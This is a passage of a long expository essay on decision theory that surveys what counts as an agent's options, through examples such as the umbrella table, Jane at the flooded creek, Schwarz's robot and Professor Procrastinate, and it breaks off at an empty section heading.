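# What decision theory assumes about choice and agency

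## What decision theory says about an agent who chooses

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs and desires affect what she chooses, or ought to choose, when she can't be certain of the results. In this literature, an agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a single person. Economists use the theory to explain what people buy and why they insure themselves, and many philosophers treat it as an account of what it means to pursue one's ends rationally, whatever they are.

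The core of decision theory is a rule about averages. Thoma's *Decision Theory* traces the rule to a 1654 correspondence about gambling between Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat, who averaged money. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that the same amount of money matters more to someone who has little, so a rich man might sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, while a pauper would be foolish to do so. Bernoulli therefore averaged utility, the worth of the money to the person who gets it, and later theorists extended the idea to anything an agent might care about.

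Much of the literature since then is about where the numbers in this average come from and whether a rational person must choose according to it. The options are usually taken as given, but the theory gives no verdict without them. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out in *Objects of Choice* (2020) that someone who knew exactly what a rational person believed and wanted still could not predict what she would do without also knowing which options she was comparing.

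### The decision table

Suppose a woman is going out for the afternoon and wonders whether to take an umbrella. Her credence in rain, meaning her degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.3.

| Option | Rain (credence 0.3) | Dry (credence 0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 8 | 7.4 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 7 |

Each row of the table is an option she is comparing. Each column is a state, a way the world might be that affects the result and is not up to her. The states must be defined so that exactly one of them is true. Each cell stands for an outcome, such as walking home soaked or carrying an umbrella all afternoon for nothing. A full description of an outcome would cover everything she cares about, but the table gives only its utility, a number for how much she wants it.

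To find an option's expected utility, she multiplies the utility of each outcome by her credence in the state that leads to it, and adds up the products:

EU(A) = Σ Cr(S) × U(A, S)

Here A is the option, S stands for each state in turn, Cr is her credence and U is her utility. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7. She should therefore take it, according to the rule of maximizing expected utility. If her credence in rain were 0.25, the options would tie at 7.5, and if it were lower, she should leave the umbrella. If the afternoon stays dry, she will get 8 when she could have had 10, but her choice will still have been rational, because its rationality depends on what she believed and wanted when she made it.

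Using numbers to represent a person's confidence needs some defence. Ahmed, in *Evidential Decision Theory*, credits a 1926 paper by Frank Ramsey with showing how to measure confidence. He adds that a person's confidence in an event need not match how often such events happen, because she may not know how often they do. One way to start measuring her confidence is to look at which bets she prefers. If she would rather bet on heads than on tails for the same prize, she presumably thinks heads more likely.

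Ramsey also saw how to measure utility, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern turned the method into a theorem in 1944. The method sets her worst outcome at 0 and her best at 10, then finds the gamble between those two that she would accept as a fair swap for an outcome in the middle. If she is indifferent between carrying an umbrella on a dry day and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of the best outcome and a 0.2 chance of the worst, the dry day with the umbrella gets an 8. The two ends of the scale are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, but the relative spacing of the outcomes is not. If a soaking had a utility of 3 instead of 0, her four outcomes would keep their order, but leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 7.9, which is higher than that of taking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses its own umbrella table to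 make the same point, that knowing the order in which someone ranks her outcomes is not enough to tell her what to do.

Nothing in this makes her selfish. She may put a stranger's comfort above her own, and the utilities will reflect it.

### Two pictures of an option

A phrase such as "take the umbrella" is enough for a calculation, but a general theory has to specify what kind of thing each row of the table represents. Most theorists have given one of two answers.

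The older one belongs to the statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, a book that first appeared in 1954. Savage's example is an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl and a sixth, which may be rotten, lies beside it. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Breaking it into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, and no omelet and five ruined eggs if it is rotten. For Savage there is nothing more to the option than that. If two options led to the same outcome in every state, there would be no point in counting them as two, so an option (Savage's word is "act") simply *is* a function from states to outcomes:

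f(good) = a six-egg omelet

f(rotten) = no omelet, and five good eggs destroyed

This picture is attractive partly because it builds the cook's ignorance into the option. The function f does not specify whether the egg is rotten, and it shouldn't, since she has to choose without knowing.

The drawback is that most of the functions in Savage's theory are not options in any ordinary sense, and nothing in the mathematics separates them from the few that are. Savage proved that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, such as never running in a circle, then she ranks her options exactly as someone who maximized expected utility would, and only one set of credences fits her ranking. But the proof requires her to have preferences over *every* function from states to outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a function that assigns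 a miserable wet stroll to both rainy and fine weather, which no one could carry out.

Savage also included later decisions in a single option. If the egg turns out rotten, the cook will have to decide what to do about breakfast, so Savage made the option to break the egg into the bowl and, in case of disaster, have toast. Taken to its limit, this approach makes every choice a choice of one policy for the rest of one's life, which Savage called "utterly ridiculous" as a task for human beings. People have to work with smaller parts of that problem, and Savage admitted to having no general criterion for selecting them.

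The philosopher Richard Jeffrey did away with the functions. In the framework that he and the mathematician Ethan Bolker set out in 1965, options, states and outcomes are all propositions, which can be thought of as sets of possible worlds. The proposition that it rains is the set of worlds in which it rains, and the proposition that the woman takes her umbrella is the set of worlds in which she takes it. In *Decision*, Jeffrey describes choosing as deciding to make some proposition true. An option's worth, or "desirability", is the utility she expects supposing the proposition is true. She can assess the weather in the same way, so she may prefer a sunny tomorrow to a wet one while knowing that she can do nothing about it.

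This removes the impossible strolls, because she needs preferences only over propositions to which she gives some credence. But it also removes any formal distinction between options and other propositions. "I take the umbrella" and "it rains" each have a credence and a desirability, and only their content shows that the first is up to her. She also has act-credences, which are degrees of belief about which of her present options she will take, and some philosophers think a deliberating agent cannot have them. Anyone who applies Jeffrey's theory must still pick out the propositions that are "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases" (Jeffrey, quoted in Skyrms 1990), and Skyrms observes that this takes causal judgment. David Lewis's definition of an option is one attempt to make Jeffrey's phrase exact.

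So the hard part is specifying what the agent can do, and this has to happen before either theory can be applied. For Savage, that means specifying which functions she can realize, and for Jeffrey, which propositions she can make true.

### The evidential and the causal formula

The umbrella calculation used the same credence in rain for both rows. That does no harm there, but it can lead to serious mistakes in other cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. Suppose passing has a utility of 10 and the effort of studying has a utility of −1. If his credence in passing is the same number p in both rows, studying has an expected utility of 10p − 1 and not studying has 10p, so not studying is better whatever p is. His mistake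 is using the same p for both rows. If he gives himself a 0.9 chance of passing if he studies and 0.3 if he does not, studying comes to 8 and not studying to 3.

Savage's remedy was to redraw the table until no option makes any state more or less likely. Jeffrey's was to let the credences vary with the option, and that gives the formula of evidential decision theory (EDT):

EU(A) = Σ Cr(S | A) × U(A & S)

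The term Cr(S | A) is the agent's credence in the state conditional on the option, which is her credence in S and A together divided by her credence in A. Jeffrey called the expected value calculated from these credences the option's news value, meaning how glad she would be to learn that she was going to take it.

Causal decision theory (CDT) has several formulas. Robert Stalnaker proposed one in a letter to Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978. In place of Cr(S | A) it has the agent's credence in a conditional, that if she were to do A, then S would obtain. This runs into difficulty over such things as coins that nobody tosses. It may be true neither that the coin would have landed heads nor that it would have landed tails, and then the credences need not add up to 1. Lewis's version of 1981 avoids the conditionals:

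EU(A) = Σ Cr(K) × U(A & K)

Each K is a "dependency hypothesis", a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. Three hypotheses are enough for the student: he passes only if he studies (credence 0.6), he passes either way (0.3), or he fails either way (0.1). Studying has a utility of 9 on the first two hypotheses and −1 on the third, for an average of 8 when weighted by credence. Not studying has a utility of 10 on the second and 0 on the others, for a weighted average of 3.

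Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) agree in most everyday choices. Under EDT, an option gets credit for any good state it is a sign of, whereas under CDT it gets credit only for what it would bring about. Newcomb's problem, in which someone has already predicted the agent's choice, is the standard case where this difference leads the theories to recommend different options.

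### What the theory is used for

Schwarz distinguishes three roles a decision theory might have. A *descriptive* theory explains or predicts what people choose. A *normative* theory concerns what they ought to choose, given their beliefs and desires. A *constitutive* theory specifies what it is to have those beliefs and desires.

The descriptive and normative uses therefore require different things of the agent. For the descriptive use, the rows of the table must be alternatives she actually distinguishes between, or the prediction will fail. Savage thought the theory "crude and shallow" when used this way, though useful within limits, and cared mainly about using it normatively, "to police my own decisions for consistency". For the normative use, she must be able to take the option the theory ranks highest, because it would be unfair to call her irrational for not doing something she couldn't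 do.

Thoma distinguishes the normative use of decision theory from an action-guiding use, in which the agent consults the theory to decide. A person who has never heard of expected utility can still pass the normative test by choosing the option that maximizes it. If she is bad at arithmetic, she may even do better by relying on rules of thumb. Schwarz goes further and denies that even ideally rational people would consciously compute expected utilities whenever they faced a choice.

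The constitutive use comes from work by Donald Davidson and Lewis on how anyone could discover what another person thinks from her actions alone. They answered that an interpreter has to look for beliefs and desires that make sense of her conduct, and Lewis argued that expected utility theory captures what "making sense" amounts to. Her conduct has to fit this pattern only as a whole, so an isolated lapse doesn't matter. But if she departed from the pattern most of the time, there would no longer be grounds for assigning her any particular beliefs and desires.

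Philosophers also disagree about whether credences and utilities are real quantities in the mind, and this affects what "maximizing" can mean. The view Thoma calls realist holds that they are, and that a person can in principle inspect them and choose accordingly. The constructivist view holds that they are a convenient way of summarizing her preferences. A constructivist cannot coherently tell the woman with the umbrella to maximize her expected utility. If her preferences are consistent, she already does so by acting on them, and if they are not, she has no utility function to maximize. On this view, maximizing is not something she does in addition to preferring and acting, which makes it harder to see it as a way of controlling what she does.

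### Acting on a decision

Decision theorists mostly leave it to the philosophy of action to explain how the top-ranked option turns into a movement of the body. The standard account there derives from a 1963 paper by Davidson. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, it holds, roughly, that someone acts intentionally if and only if the right mental states cause, in the right way, what she does. Those states must make sense of the act from her point of view. The woman wants to stay dry and believes that an umbrella will keep her dry, and this desire and belief cause her to pick it up. In Schwarz's version, the beliefs and desires cause a decision, which is the mental event that settles what to do, and the decision causes the act.

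The standard account includes the words "in the right way" because of cases like one Davidson described in 1973. A climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. He intends to let go, and the intention so unnerves him that his grip loosens. The right mental states caused the movement he intended, but loosening his grip was not something he did. Philosophers have found it very hard to say in general terms what goes wrong in such cases, and this remains the most persistent problem for the account.

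The climber also poses another problem for decision theory. Letting go might well have ranked highest among his options. His behaviour would then fit the ranking, and his own beliefs and desires produced it, but he was not in control of it. Schwarz illustrates a modest kind of control by comparing a person falling out of a helicopter, who will reach the ground whatever she thinks, with a hiker at a junction, who will go left or right depending on what she believes and wants. In a way, the climber's behaviour also depended on what he believed and wanted.

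A stronger notion of control involves deliberation, which means considering the features of one's options and being led by them to a decision. An agent has *deliberative control* when deliberation governs her conduct, either because she is actively deliberating or because she would deliberate and correct her conduct if needed. The second case matters because much of what people do is habit. A woman who picks up her umbrella every morning without thinking may still have deliberative control over doing so, provided she would stop and think if she noticed a cloudless sky. It is a further question whether reliably taking the best-ranked option gives an agent deliberative control, and Philip Pettit's account of deliberation is relevant to it.

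In the umbrella case, it is clear what the woman chooses, both options are open to her, and she settles which one she takes. Philosophers and economists have devised cases in which one or another of these is in doubt. What does an agent choose if she does not know whether her attempt will succeed, if the act is months away, or if her ranking of it depends on how it is described? Must her options really be open, or is it enough that she thinks they are? When she takes the option that ranks highest given her beliefs and desires, is she controlling what she does, or does her action merely match the ranking?

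## A hiker at a flooded creek: what counts as an option

Jane is hiking when her trail reaches a fast, thigh-deep creek. She could ford it, go upstream to look for an easier crossing, or turn back. She is strong enough to get across, but she seriously doubts it. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, concludes that she ought not to ford the creek. This answer is surprisingly hard to derive from decision theory.

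Suppose that getting across the creek has a utility of 10 for the hiker, going upstream 6, and being carried off by the current −20. Her credence that she is strong enough to cross is 0.5.

| What she ranks | Strong enough (credence 0.5) | Not strong enough (credence 0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fording the creek | 10 | impossible | 10 |
| Deciding to ford the creek | 10 | −20 | −5 |
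| Going upstream | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Fording a creek includes reaching the other side, so the probability that the current carries Jane off, given that she fords it, is zero. Fording therefore scores 10 even if her credence in getting across is only 0.01. Deciding to ford can end either way. If her credence in getting across is 0.5, deciding to ford scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5, which is worse than going upstream. It would be the best option only if her credence were above about 0.87.

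Evidential and causal decision theory both run into this trouble, since both evaluate an option on the supposition that the agent takes it.

### Hedden's three requirements

Hedden writes about the subjective ought, which depends on what the agent believes about the world. If someone gives a friend pills for a headache, justifiably believing they are painkillers, she has done what she subjectively ought to do, even if the pills are rat poison. Hedden wants this "ought" to guide choices, provide a fair basis for criticism, and predict what rational people do. He argues that it can do so only if options meet three requirements.

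Under the ability requirement, something is an option for an agent only if she can do it. The proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago has a very high expected utility, but there is no sense in which Jane ought to bring it about. Under the belief requirement, she must also believe that she can do it, which excludes fording the creek. Under what one might call the same-mind requirement, her options must depend only on her beliefs and desires, so anyone with the same beliefs and desires has the same options.

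Hedden supports the same-mind requirement by imagining Twin Jane, who has exactly the same beliefs and desires as Jane and faces a creek of her own, but cannot ford it. If fording were an option only for Jane, she ought to ford and Twin Jane ought to turn back, though neither could tell from anything she knows which of these she ought to do. If both went home, only Jane would deserve criticism.

Each of the obvious accounts of options breaks one of these requirements. If Jane's options are whatever she can actually do, fording is one of them despite her doubts. If they are whatever she believes she can do, an overconfident hiker ought to ford a creek she cannot ford. Hedden also considers a compromise, where Jane's options are whatever she knows she can do. But suppose Jane and her twin are both confident. Jane then knows she can get across while Twin Jane merely believes it, so they have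 different options again.

*Options for Decision Theory* (Mullen 2018) shows that a similar compromise, which counts as options only the things a person is correctly certain they can do, can also lead to terrible advice. Suppose a man is certain that he can pull levers B and C but not lever A, when in fact he can pull A and B but not C. Pulling A or C would be great, and pulling B would be a disaster. B is the only lever he is correctly certain he can pull, so the compromise implies that he ought to pull it.

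Mullen also argues that belief is too weak a requirement and that the agent must be certain. If two levers pay the same prize and one has a 0.01 chance of jamming, she should pull the other. But the calculation rates them equally, because pulling either lever, if she manages it, gets her the prize. Koon (2020) reports in *Options Must Be External* that Hedden later dropped the belief requirement over a problem of this kind. Someone who believes, without being certain, that she can walk a tightrope across a canyon may reasonably decline to try.

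Hedden proposes that an agent's options are the decisions she can make. More exactly, her options at a time t are a maximal set of mutually exclusive propositions of the form "she decides at t to do such-and-such", each of which she can make true. "Maximal" means that the set leaves out no decision she could make instead.

This meets the ability requirement by definition. Whether it meets the other two depends on what limits a person's power to decide. Hedden cites Michael Bratman's view that a person can decide to do anything unless she believes that her decision would be ineffective. Others might hold that she must believe it would be effective, or that a strong enough aversion could make her unable to decide to commit murder. All of these limits come from her beliefs and desires. Jane and Twin Jane can therefore make the same decisions, and if they know what they believe and desire, they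 know which decisions those are.

Ranking decisions also means counting the bad consequences of deciding itself. Hedden imagines someone who would like to skip church but believes that God punishes people who decide to skip it and spares those who forget or oversleep. If she thinks she is quite likely to forget, staying at home may have a high expected utility. Deciding to stay at home does not, and Hedden thinks the decision is what should be evaluated, because she cannot choose to forget. He also uses his view to dissolve Chisholm's paradox, which is about whether to accept a task you expect never to finish.

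In *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, Pollock (2002) says that deciding to run for Congress might anger his wife and make him feel guilty, but actually running might do neither, because she might get excited about it. He concludes that one should not judge running by the results of deciding to run. But he can't run without deciding to, so if the decision would start a quarrel, the quarrel counts against running.

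### One act under several descriptions

Replacing acts with decisions does not settle how to describe what the agent is choosing. In Schwarz's example, a walker finds a shrub one Sunday afternoon and eats a berry from it. It is a blueberry, but for all she knows, it is a poisonous tutsan berry. We can correctly describe what she did as eating a berry, eating a blueberry, or eating a berry on a Sunday.

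Philosophers of action disagree about how many things the hiker did. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson held that she performed one act, which can be described in several ways. Arthur Danto and Alvin Goldman would count several acts. On their view, someone who types the letter "t" by moving her left index finger performs two acts, one by means of the other. Schwarz adopts the one-act view and Pollock the several-act view, and both treat this as a choice of terminology.

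The calculation goes wrong in the same way on either view. Suppose the walker has a credence of 0.1 that the berry is poisonous, and that eating a blueberry has a utility of 5, being poisoned −100 and walking on 0. Eating a berry from the shrub has an expected utility of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−100) = −5.5. Eating a blueberry from the shrub has an expected utility of 5, because blueberries don't cause tutsan poisoning, yet she would move her hand in exactly the same way. If there is one act, she needs the right description of it, and if there are several, she needs to rank the right one. In either case, "eating a blueberry" includes the information that the berry is a blueberry, which she doesn't know.

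A description can also leave out too much. "Eating something" does not specify whether the hiker eats the berry or a cracker from her bag. In an example from Schwarz, someone is rewarded for closing her eyes unintentionally and punished for closing them intentionally. She decides to keep them open, so if she does close them, it will probably be by accident. Closing her eyes therefore has a high expected utility, even though she cannot decide to close them by accident.

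Schwarz starts from a definition of "can" to say in general which descriptions are suitable. A decision is *available* to an agent if some possible variation in her beliefs and desires would lead her to make it. She *can* do something if some available decision would result in her doing it. In this sense, she can't believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, because no decision would give her that belief. Jane can ford her creek and Twin Jane can't, regardless of whether they think they can.

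Schwarz then proposes three conditions that connect what an agent can do with the options in her decision table:

- **Ability:** a proposition is an option only if she can make it true.
- **Cover:** for anything she can make true, there is some option that would make it true if she chose it. A table for a fork in the path may not leave out the left turn.
- **Maximality:** no option entails another. If raising her left hand and raising her right hand are options, raising a hand is not a third.

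Eating a blueberry passes the Ability condition, so excluding it requires a further condition. One candidate requires the agent to be certain that she can make the proposition true. This fails if she has two berries in front of her and knows that one is a blueberry, but not which one. She is then certain that she can eat the blueberry, yet "eat the blueberry" is useless as an option. Schwarz prefers a condition he calls Deliberational Certainty, under which a proposition is an option only if she could rationally become certain of it just by making a decision. This excludes eating the blueberry, because no decision could make her certain that she was about to eat it.

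### The most detailed thing one can make true

Hedden attributes to Jeffrey and Lewis the view that options are simply what an agent can do. But the passages he quotes from Jeffrey fit this reading poorly. One describes an option, to a first approximation, as a sentence that the agent "can be sure is true, if he wishes it to be true", and Jane can't be sure of fording the creek by wishing to.

Lewis's definition has more parts. An agent's options form a partition, meaning a set of propositions of which exactly one is true. He can make any of them true at will, and he cannot at will make true anything more specific than one of them. Schwarz objects in the blog post *What are our options? (again)* that Hedden has overlooked the conditions about partitions and specificity. His example is Bob, who has a button in front of him that works a light, though Bob is not certain of this. There are four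 possibilities:

| | The button is a light switch | It is not |
|---|---|---|
| Bob presses it | A1 | A2 |
| Bob does not press it | A3 | A4 |

Bob can make A1 true by pressing the button and turning on the light. He can also make A3 true by leaving the button alone, since it is in fact a light switch. So if A1 is an option, A3 should be one too. Options must form a partition, so some further option would have to cover A2 and A4. But those are true only if the button is not a light switch, and Bob can't stop it from being one. A1 is therefore not an option. By the same reasoning, fording the creek is not an option for Jane, because completing the partition would take an option that requires her to be too weak to ford it.

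Schwarz thinks the real problem with Lewis's definition is that it often leaves the agent with no options. In an earlier post, *What are our options?*, he points out that someone who can raise her hand can also make it true that she raises her hand and Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon. This is more specific than raising her hand, so by Lewis's definition raising her hand is not an option. Every option would have to include Caesar's crossing, so the options would not form a partition, because none would cover the possibility that Caesar did not cross. On a quiz show where raising a hand is a bet that Caesar crossed, an option that included the crossing would be certain to win.

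Schwarz's first repair was that no option may entail a fact that the agent does not control and is uncertain about. He later decided this was too weak. Suppose Bob wins a prize if he presses a button and it is a light switch, or if he leaves it alone and it is not. He thinks it probably is one, so he presses it and wins. He seems to have made it true that he pressed the button if and only if it was a light switch. This proposition does not entail that the button is a light switch, so the repair allows it as an option. But an option described that way is certain to win the prize, so the calculation again leaves out Bob's doubts.

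### Whether anyone can always decide, or even try

According to Pollock, decision theory gives sensible advice only if agents can perform without fail whatever actions they are choosing among, an assumption he calls *action omnipotence*. In his example, he would enjoy a film more than staying at home with a book, but he can get to the cinema only by bus, and there is a 50% chance of a bus strike. The possible strike does not affect the expected utility of going to the film, because he can go only if there is no strike.

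The usual remedy is to rank trying to go to the film instead. Pollock used to accept this, but he came to think that people cannot always try. Suppose that someone shows you a wooden block, burns it in front of you and then asks you to paint it red. Nothing you could do would count as trying. Even if the burning was a trick and the block still exists, you can't try, because you believe that it is gone. Ranking decisions may not help either, since it is unclear whether an addicted smoker can decide to stop smoking. And a decision always comes before the act, even if only by seconds, so the agent can't be certain that she will still be able to try when it is time to act.

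Pollock's solution is to keep ordinary actions as the things people choose and to change what they maximize. He defines the expected utility of an action A as

P(can try A) × [EV(try A) − EV(nothing | can try A)]

where P is probability, EV is the expected value in the usual sense, and "nothing" means taking none of the alternatives under consideration. He subtracts the value of doing nothing because it is only the gain from trying that should shrink when one may be unable to try. Suppose that someone will get $10 whatever she does. Action A would bring her another $10, but there is only a 50% chance that she will be able to try it. Action B would certainly bring her $1. If she discounted the totals, A would come to 0.5 × $20 = $10 and B to $11, and she would wrongly choose B. Pollock's formula gives 0.5 × $10 = $5 for A and $1 for B. He proves that this gives the same ranking as comparing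 the ordinary expected values of conditional policies, under which the agent attempts an action if she turns out to be able to, and otherwise does nothing.

Hedden also has to deal with a case from a 1969 paper by Harry Frankfurt, in which a demon watches the agent's brain and will strike her down if she is about to make a particular decision. She can't make that decision, but she doesn't know the demon is there. Hedden replies that the demon has deprived her of the capacities a person needs before rationality can demand anything of her, so there is nothing she ought to do.

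Koon thinks this excuses too much. Imagine a man with some savings who can invest them wisely, spend them on lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel would stop him if he were about to choose the woodchipper, but would not interfere with the other two choices. He buys the tickets. It is surely fair to criticize him for not investing, so the angel has removed one option and left the other two. Hedden later narrowed the exemption to people whose apparently best option is the one the demon blocks. Koon replaces the angel with an imp who blocks only the investment, and observes that the man would still be irrational to prefer the woodchipper to the tickets.

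In both stories, the man's options depend on a creature outside his mind, which contradicts the same-mind requirement. Koon also gives a more general argument that does not involve demons. For any agent at any moment, there could be someone in exactly the same mental state who is about to die, perhaps because a bus she has not seen is about to hit her. Deciding takes time she does not have, so by the ability requirement she has no options. By the same-mind requirement, the original agent has none either. Hedden's requirements together therefore imply that nobody ever has any options. Hedden has said elsewhere that an ideally rational being would need no time to decide, but this does not solve the problem for people who do need time.

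Koon keeps the ability requirement but gives up the same-mind requirement, which leaves little reason to restrict options to decisions. Koon proposes that each option is a complete combination of small movements, specifying what the agent does over the next brief interval with every muscle and mental faculty under her conscious control. Setting off on the left foot and setting off on the right are different options. People know which simple movements they can make about as well as they know which decisions they can make, but they can be wrong about both. Koon accepts the uncomfortable result that if the man with the imp buys lottery tickets of his own accord, believing he could have invested, he has still done what he ought to do.

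Mullen instead holds that an agent's options are, in ordinary cases, the decisions she is certain she can make, whether or not she really can. He preserves the link between "ought" and "can" by changing the rule, so that she ought to do *as much as she can* of the best option. The woman in front of the bus then has options like anyone else's, but there is nothing she ought to do, because she can't do any part of them. This blocks the step in Koon's argument from having no abilities to having no options. Koon and Mullen have little to disagree about at the creek, because even Twin Jane can decide to ford it and can take the first step into the water.

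### The marksman and the robot

None of this helps with agents who have more control than they can describe. Schwarz takes an example from a 1968 paper by Jeffrey, in which an experienced marksman aims at a distant target. The marksman adjusts his posture to the wind and to what he knows about his rifle, and his control is so fine that he is in effect choosing among thousands of combinations of forces in his joints. The Cover condition requires an option for each combination. Deliberational Certainty requires that he could become certain of each one just by deciding on it, but he has no idea what the combinations are.

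If the marksman's options are decisions, we still have to choose how to describe them. "He decides to shoot at the target" fits many different postures. "He decides to set his joints in manner V" specifies one, but he doesn't know that this is what he is deciding. Schwarz imagines a prize for making exactly that decision. If it were one of the marksman's options, and he knew about the prize, he would be irrational not to win it, which is absurd. The same prize would be a problem for Koon, whose list of movements includes every posture the marksman could adopt.

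One could reply that the marksman chooses only to aim, and that his nervous system selects the posture. Schwarz answers that the marksman's goals and knowledge explain why he points the rifle in one direction and not the opposite one, so the direction is a voluntary choice.

Even when there are only two options, it is hard to be certain that both are available. Schwarz is fairly sure that he can raise his arms, but he gives some credence to the possibility that they have just stopped working. If raising them were an option, it would probably beat keeping them down, merely because he couldn't raise them if he were paralysed. This is a milder form of Jane's mistake. He could instead count deciding to raise them as the option, but he might be unsure what he had decided, or whether he had really decided anything.

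Jeffrey responded by dropping the requirement of certainty. He had noticed a similar problem about learning. A glance at a cloudy sky makes people confident, but not certain, that it is cloudy, and it may not make them certain of anything else either, even of how the sky looks. Jeffrey therefore let experience assign new probabilities directly to a set of propositions. He suggested that choosing works in the same way, so that an option is an assignment of probabilities to the things the agent might end up doing. Jane's option would be a 0.5 probability of getting across and a 0.5 probability of being carried off.

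Schwarz thinks there is "something deeply right" about this, but that it does not explain where the probabilities come from. His example is a robot whose decision module can send a command, L, that normally makes it move left. A slippery floor or a glass wall might interfere, and the robot gives this a probability of 0.2. Its option is then to move left with probability 0.8 and stay put with probability 0.2. If it learns that the floor is probably slippery, these probabilities might change to 0.5 each. A programmer could give the robot a fixed formula for calculating them from its beliefs about floors and walls, but then it could never discover for itself when the command works.

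Schwarz's solution is to let the robot assign probabilities to a special item, L\*, as well as to ordinary propositions about floors and walls. L\* is a tag that stands for the command L but does not describe it or anything else. Only a mechanism that sends L whenever the robot chooses L\* connects the two. The robot starts with some probability of moving left given L\*. When it chooses L\*, it becomes certain of L\*, observes what happens next, and adjusts that probability.

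He proposes to model all rational choice like this. Deliberation ends in a *control state*, which directs the body or the attention, or commits the agent to a plan. This is what he means by a decision, and it need not be conscious. Each control state X has its own tag X\*, which he calls a primitive option proposition, and these tags are what the agent ranks:

EU(X\*) = Σ Cr(O | X\*) × U(O)

Here O stands for each possible outcome. If F\* is the tag for the control state that would send Jane into the creek, her credence that she will get across, given F\*, is 0.5, and the expected utility of F\* is −5.

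The model removes several difficulties. The marksman can have thousands of tags without being able to describe the postures that go with them. No tag entails another, so Maximality holds. Becoming certain of a tag by choosing it is harmless, because the tag has no content about the world that could turn out to be false. Jeffrey's probability assignments follow from the agent's credences given each tag, and she can revise them as she learns. The model also helps fill a gap in Savage's theory, which treats options as functions from states to outcomes but leaves open which function goes with a given act. If the walker is certain that choosing a tag would lead to a pleasant snack in one state and to poisoning in another, those pairs of states and outcomes make up the function.

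In practice nobody needs to write tags in a decision table, because ordinary descriptions such as "eat a berry from the shrub" work well enough when the chance of failure would not affect the result. Schwarz, in *The Mystery of Agency*, adds that people normally ignore far-fetched possibilities when they say what someone ought to do. They say that a doctor ought to give her patient drug A, without considering whether someone has swapped the contents of the packets. Once that possibility comes up, they say only that she ought to give whatever is in the packet marked A, or that she ought to try to give drug A. Jane's doubts are too serious to ignore, so "ford the creek" is a bad description from the start.

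The model's main limitation is that it does not cover agents who lack full control over their decisions. Suppose a hiker has good reason to turn left at a fork, but a demon will strike her down if she is about to decide to do so. She still has a tag for turning left even though she can't choose to turn left, which violates the Ability condition. Schwarz sets such cases aside by restricting decision theory to agents who can bring about every control state for which they have a tag.

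He admits that he may also have to set aside agents who merely suspect that they lack control. If the hiker thinks that there might be a demon, she seems to have a reason not to decide to turn left. But the demon would strike before she had decided, so her credence that it strikes, given that she decides to turn left, is zero. Her fear therefore doesn't affect the calculation, just as Jane's fear of the current didn't. For these cases, Mullen proposes treating a conditional as the option: if she were able to decide to turn left, she would decide to turn left. This conditional can be true even if the demon is there, so the danger affects the calculation again. The same problem can arise without demons, since smokers may well doubt whether they are able to decide to quit.

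### Options in the world or in the mind

These proposals are mostly about which options decision theory should rank. In *Options as mentalia*, a paper for the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP) in Utrecht, Polaris Koi asks which options people actually choose from and how they come to have them. Koi observes that economists and other decision scientists usually treat options as alternatives that exist in the world independently of the agent's mind. On this view, someone deciding where to take her partner for dinner is choosing among all the restaurants in town, including those she has never heard of.

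One could shorten the list by removing the restaurants she doesn't know about. Koi thinks this is not enough, because some options don't already exist in the world. A painter deciding what to paint, for example, is imagining something new. Koi therefore proposes that all options are mental representations. On this view, an option is a course of behaviour that the agent represents as a guide for her own conduct and believes she can carry out. This also explains why people choose from short lists when the world offers endless possibilities, since a mind can produce only a limited number of representations.

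The account distinguishes two ways something can fail to be an option. A young person may never have imagined becoming a doctor because she lacks information. Or she may be able to imagine it but still not have it as an option, because disadvantage has led her to think it is not feasible for someone like her.

Koi's options need not meet Hedden's ability requirement, because people can be wrong about what is feasible. Fording the creek is an option for both Jane and Twin Jane if both are confident that they can do it. Koi's options also don't look much like Schwarz's tags, which don't represent any course of behaviour. The marksman probably represents only a handful of things he might do, such as firing now or waiting for the wind to drop, but he can control thousands of postures. Koi's account fits the few actions the marksman considers, while Schwarz's model fits the many more things he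 can make happen by deciding.

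## A review and a toxin: whether later acts and intentions can be chosen now

Jane was unsure whether she could stand up to the current. People can also be unsure whether they will later choose to do what they are planning now. The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, whom Jackson and Pargetter discussed in *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986), following a case in a 1978 essay by the philosopher Holly Smith. In the version Baker gives in *Knowing Yourself*, the professor is invited to review a friend's new book. The friend thinks clearly but writes murkily, and the professor would bring out merits that other reviewers would miss. If he accepts, though, he won't write the review, and no review is the worst result. He is free to write it, because his procrastination is a vice and not a compulsion, but he will keep choosing to put it off.

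Suppose that accepting and writing the review has a utility of 10, declining has a utility of 5, and accepting without writing it has a utility of 0. The professor thinks there is a 0.1 chance that he will write the review if he accepts.

| What he ranks | He would write it (credence 0.1) | He would not (credence 0.9) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Declining | 5 | 5 | 5 |
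| Accepting and writing | 10 | impossible | 10 |

Accepting beats declining only if his chance of writing is above 0.5. But accepting and writing beats both, because the plan includes the writing, just as fording the creek included reaching the other side. Unlike Jane, the professor faces no external obstacle. The 0.9 represents his own free choices, and philosophers disagree about whether he may treat them as given, as he would the weather.

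### Taking one's own failures as given

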